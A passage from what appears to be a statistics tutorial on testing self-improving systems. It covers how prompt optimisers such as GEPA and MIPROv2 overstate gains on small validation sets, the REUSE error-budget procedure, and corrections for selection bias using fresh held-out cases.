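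A standard significance test at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the small model and 12.3 for the large one. A rewrite has to fix at least five answers without making any correct answer wrong to pass that test on 16 questions. The test accepted three changes in 32 runs across the four setups.

These rules did prevent some mistakes. Pooled across the four setups, 28% of the changes that greedy acceptance made with 16 questions lowered real accuracy, compared with 16% for select-then-confirm. But greedy acceptance made 69 changes and select-then-confirm only 31, and the improvements it missed would have raised accuracy at least as much as the mistakes it avoided would have lowered it. Loops like these can recover from a bad rewrite in the next round, so the comparison of final gains is not a reason to skip a safety test when a bad cutoff would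 hurt customers.

#### Prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two published programs that improve instructions automatically. GEPA rewrites instructions based on failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and searches among them. The table compares the gains implied by the validation scores with the real gains, over five seeds.

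| Program and task | Validation questions | Reported gain | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
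| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

GEPA's figures are larger because a small validation set lets it try far more versions on the same budget. After 2,250 scored answers, it had collected 91 programs with a set of 16 questions and nine with a set of 256. The best of 91 programs on 16 questions is bound to score very well. The extra search was still useful, since GEPA's real gain was about as large with the small set as with the large one, but its score on the small set was almost useless as a measure of that gain. MIPROv2 drew nearly the same instructions with both sets, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. The GEPA paper reports its results on separate test sets, so this does not cast doubt on its published gains.

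A good starting point makes the problem worse in relative terms, because little real improvement is left. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction for TREC, only 5% of its rewrites helped. In loops with 16 questions, the reported gain averaged 14.8 points, while real accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Four of the eight seeds were added after the first results were known. If the chatbot's baseline has already been through several rounds of tuning, its developer is closer to this situation than to the one-sentence start.

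The experiments covered short instructions and tasks with clear right answers, using models with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not include agents or programming tasks, where results vary between attempts at the same task and the extra noise would probably increase the bias.

### How strict the test has to become

A developer who expects many rounds needs to know how quickly the critical value must rise. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a minimum for this increase for a simple test that divides a candidate's measured gain by its standard error and adopts the best candidate if the ratio exceeds a critical value fixed in advance.

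In their model, each case comes with an endless list of fair coin flips that have nothing to do with quality. A useless candidate scores slightly higher on cases where one particular coin shows heads and slightly lower on the others. Its true gain is zero, and its measured gain is pure luck. Every candidate uses a different coin, so their errors are independent. If $K$ of them arrive in each of $t$ rounds, there are $N = tK$ chances for a false pass. Suppose that up to the first adoption the critical value never exceeds

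$$\sqrt{2(1-\eta)\ln N}$$

for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. The probability of adopting a useless candidate then approaches one as $N$ grows.

This is because the largest of $N$ independent standard normal errors is close to $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ when $N$ is large. The table compares this value with the Bonferroni critical value at a tolerance of 0.05.

| Useless candidates | Chance of a false pass at 1.645 | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Bonferroni |
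|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 2.45 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.03 | 3.29 |
| 1,600 | almost 100% | 3.84 | 4.00 |

The theorem describes how fast the critical value has to grow, but it does not give a safe value. With 20 candidates, a critical value of 2.45 would still allow a false pass about 13% of the time. The growth is slow, so a developer can test many candidates if the test set is reasonably large. But no fixed critical value is enough if the search never ends.

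The result assumes independent cases and scores that can take more than two values, and it does not cover every test of right-or-wrong answers. The number of candidates must also stay below a limit that depends on the size of the test set, about 270,000 for 1,600 cases. For cutoffs, the most important assumption is that the candidates' errors are independent. Neighbouring cutoffs on one score share much of their noise, so their critical value can rise more slowly, as the sup-t band showed earlier.

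The candidates in this proof do not respond to earlier results at all. Sun and colleagues handle candidates that do respond with a procedure called REUSE. It tells whoever proposes the changes only which candidate was adopted, if any, and never the scores. Later candidates can then depend on the test set only through the record of past decisions, and the procedure corrects for every record that could have occurred. Before round $t$, with $p$ earlier adoptions, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible records. Each candidate gets the error budget

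$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\gamma}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

These budgets sum to at most $\gamma$ over all rounds, records and candidates, so with probability at least $1-\gamma$, every system adopted during the run is a real improvement on the one it replaced. The guarantee requires a test set that is independent of the starting system and the development data. It fails if the developer looks at the test estimates before proposing the next change.

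The next table applies the budget to the chatbot's normal bound, with one candidate per round. The candidate affects 10% of cases and truly improves on the current cutoff by 0.30 points, so it has the same standard error as near.

| Round | Earlier adoptions | Error budget | Critical value | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 2.24 | 94% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00083 | 3.14 | 74% |
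| 5 | 1 | 0.00007 | 3.81 | 49% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.00006 | 3.85 | 48% |

One earlier adoption puts this developer at about the same disadvantage as fifteen more rounds without an adoption. It therefore helps to screen candidates on other data and submit only the most promising.

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a system that classifies forest types. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and they ran every method with 30 seeds. With 2,000 test cases, accepting the best measured gain led to 75 false adoptions, meaning changes that did not improve accuracy on 50,000 held-out cases. These were nearly a fifth of all its adoptions. REUSE led to no false adoptions, and its final improvement was 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for accepting the best measured gain. A plain Bonferroni correction over all 1,600 possible comparisons also led to no false adoptions,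 but its final improvement was only 2.35 points. With 10,000 test cases, the Bonferroni correction's final improvement was 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

Besides its error budget, REUSE had the advantage that only its proposer could build up a draft on 20,000 development cases before submitting it to the test. This probably explains how it gained so much from about three adoptions per run. Since the plain correction made no false adoptions either, the experiment does not show that the extra allowance for past decisions was needed. The allowance protects against a search that exploits the test set more effectively than this one did.

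### The gain to report for a cutoff that passed

The size of a passing cutoff's gain matters if, for example, the company has to decide whether to hire more staff for the handed-over cases. The safety test shows only that the gain is above zero. Among cutoffs that pass, the estimated gain is too high on average, because a cutoff is more likely to pass when luck has raised its test estimate.

The next table shows the size of this effect for single candidates tested on 1,600 cases, assuming the true improvements are half the tuning estimates.

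| Candidate | True improvement | Chance of passing | Average estimate when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.15 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 47% | 0.38 |
| Far | 0.275 | 31% | 0.54 |

The less likely a cutoff is to pass, the more its estimate overstates the gain when it does. If the true improvements equalled the tuning estimates, the near cutoff would pass 98% of the time, and its average estimate would be within 0.01 points of the true gain.

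CSPI-MT's last step uses all 2,000 cases to re-estimate the gain from each cutoff that passed. This does not remove the bias and can add to it, because the tuning cases also favoured these cutoffs. If the middle cutoff truly gains 0.25 points, had a tuning estimate of 0.50 and passes with the average test estimate of 0.38, the combined estimate is 0.41. Choosing the highest of several such estimates raises the figure further.

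#### Corrections that need no new data

The developer can report the lower bound from the safety test as a cautious estimate of the gain. With several candidates, the developer can use the simultaneous bound for whichever cutoff is adopted. If the test set gave the same estimates as the tuning set and the developer adopted the far cutoff, the reported gain would be at least 0.06 points. If the middle cutoff's true gain is 0.25 points and the developer tests only that cutoff, the lower bound exceeds the true gain in 5% of all runs, but in about 10% of the runs in which the cutoff passes.

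Conditional selective inference, the method from the previous section for choosing and testing on the same data, can also correct the estimated gain. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey develop estimates and intervals that remain valid given which option won in *Inference on Winners* (2024). The same idea works for a cutoff that passed a test. The corrected estimate is the true improvement at which the observed estimate would be the median of all passing estimates. For middle, whose test estimate must exceed 0.26 to pass, the correction is as follows.

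| Test estimate | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | −1.4 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Adjusting for selection hardly changes the estimate for a clear pass, but it turns a narrow pass of 0.27 into an absurd loss of 1.4 points per case. That figure isn't good evidence of a real loss, because an estimate just above the limit carries almost no information about the size of the gain once selection is taken into account. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method that combines the conditional intervals with simultaneous ones and is valid on average over the options that might have won.

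Shrinkage works well on average if the prior is good, but in a loop it does not correct for the luck that the current version has accumulated, because that luck shifts every candidate's measured gain equally. Hu and Tang found that shrinkage removed nearly all of the average overstatement across their runs with 16 questions, but within single setups the shrunken gains still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

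#### Fresh cases

The most dependable correction is to score the first and current versions on cases that were not used in any choice. Hu and Tang compared this correction with the loop's own report and with shrinkage. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random variation and is given in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | Bias, 16 selection questions | Typical error | Bias, 256 selection questions | Typical error |
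|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 10.8 | 15.5 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Score after shrinkage | 0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 64 fresh questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

For loops that selected on 16 questions, estimating the gain on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error by almost two-thirds. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the loop had used. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as much as the average real gain in those runs. With 256 selection questions, the loop's biased score was closer to the truth than either fresh estimate, because the bias was small and the fresh samples were noisy. A correction therefore helps most when the selection set was small or the search was long.

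For the chatbot, if the middle cutoff truly gains 0.25 points, estimates that pass the test have a typical error of about 0.16 points. An estimate from 400 fresh cases would be unbiased, but its standard error would be 0.32 points, twice as large. The developer would need about 1,500 fresh cases to do better than the biased estimate from the test. It could collect these by continuing to assign a share of cases by coin flip after adopting the cutoff, which would also show whether the gain shrinks as customers or the chatbot change.

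Hu and Tang recommend reporting a held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection. Simulations by Berman and colleagues suggested that this correction matters less for deciding which cutoff to adopt.

After several rounds, the developer may want to report the total gain. Adding up the estimated gains of all adopted changes also adds up their biases. Sun and colleagues give two lower bounds on the total. One is the sum of the lower bounds for each step. The other compares the current version directly with the original and subtracts only one margin of error, so it is often much tighter. Suppose three adopted changes affect separate groups of cases, and each has an estimated gain of 0.20 points with a standard error of 0.079. Before any correction for the number of rounds, the sum of the three bounds is 0.21 points, while the direct comparison gives a lower bound of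 0.37.
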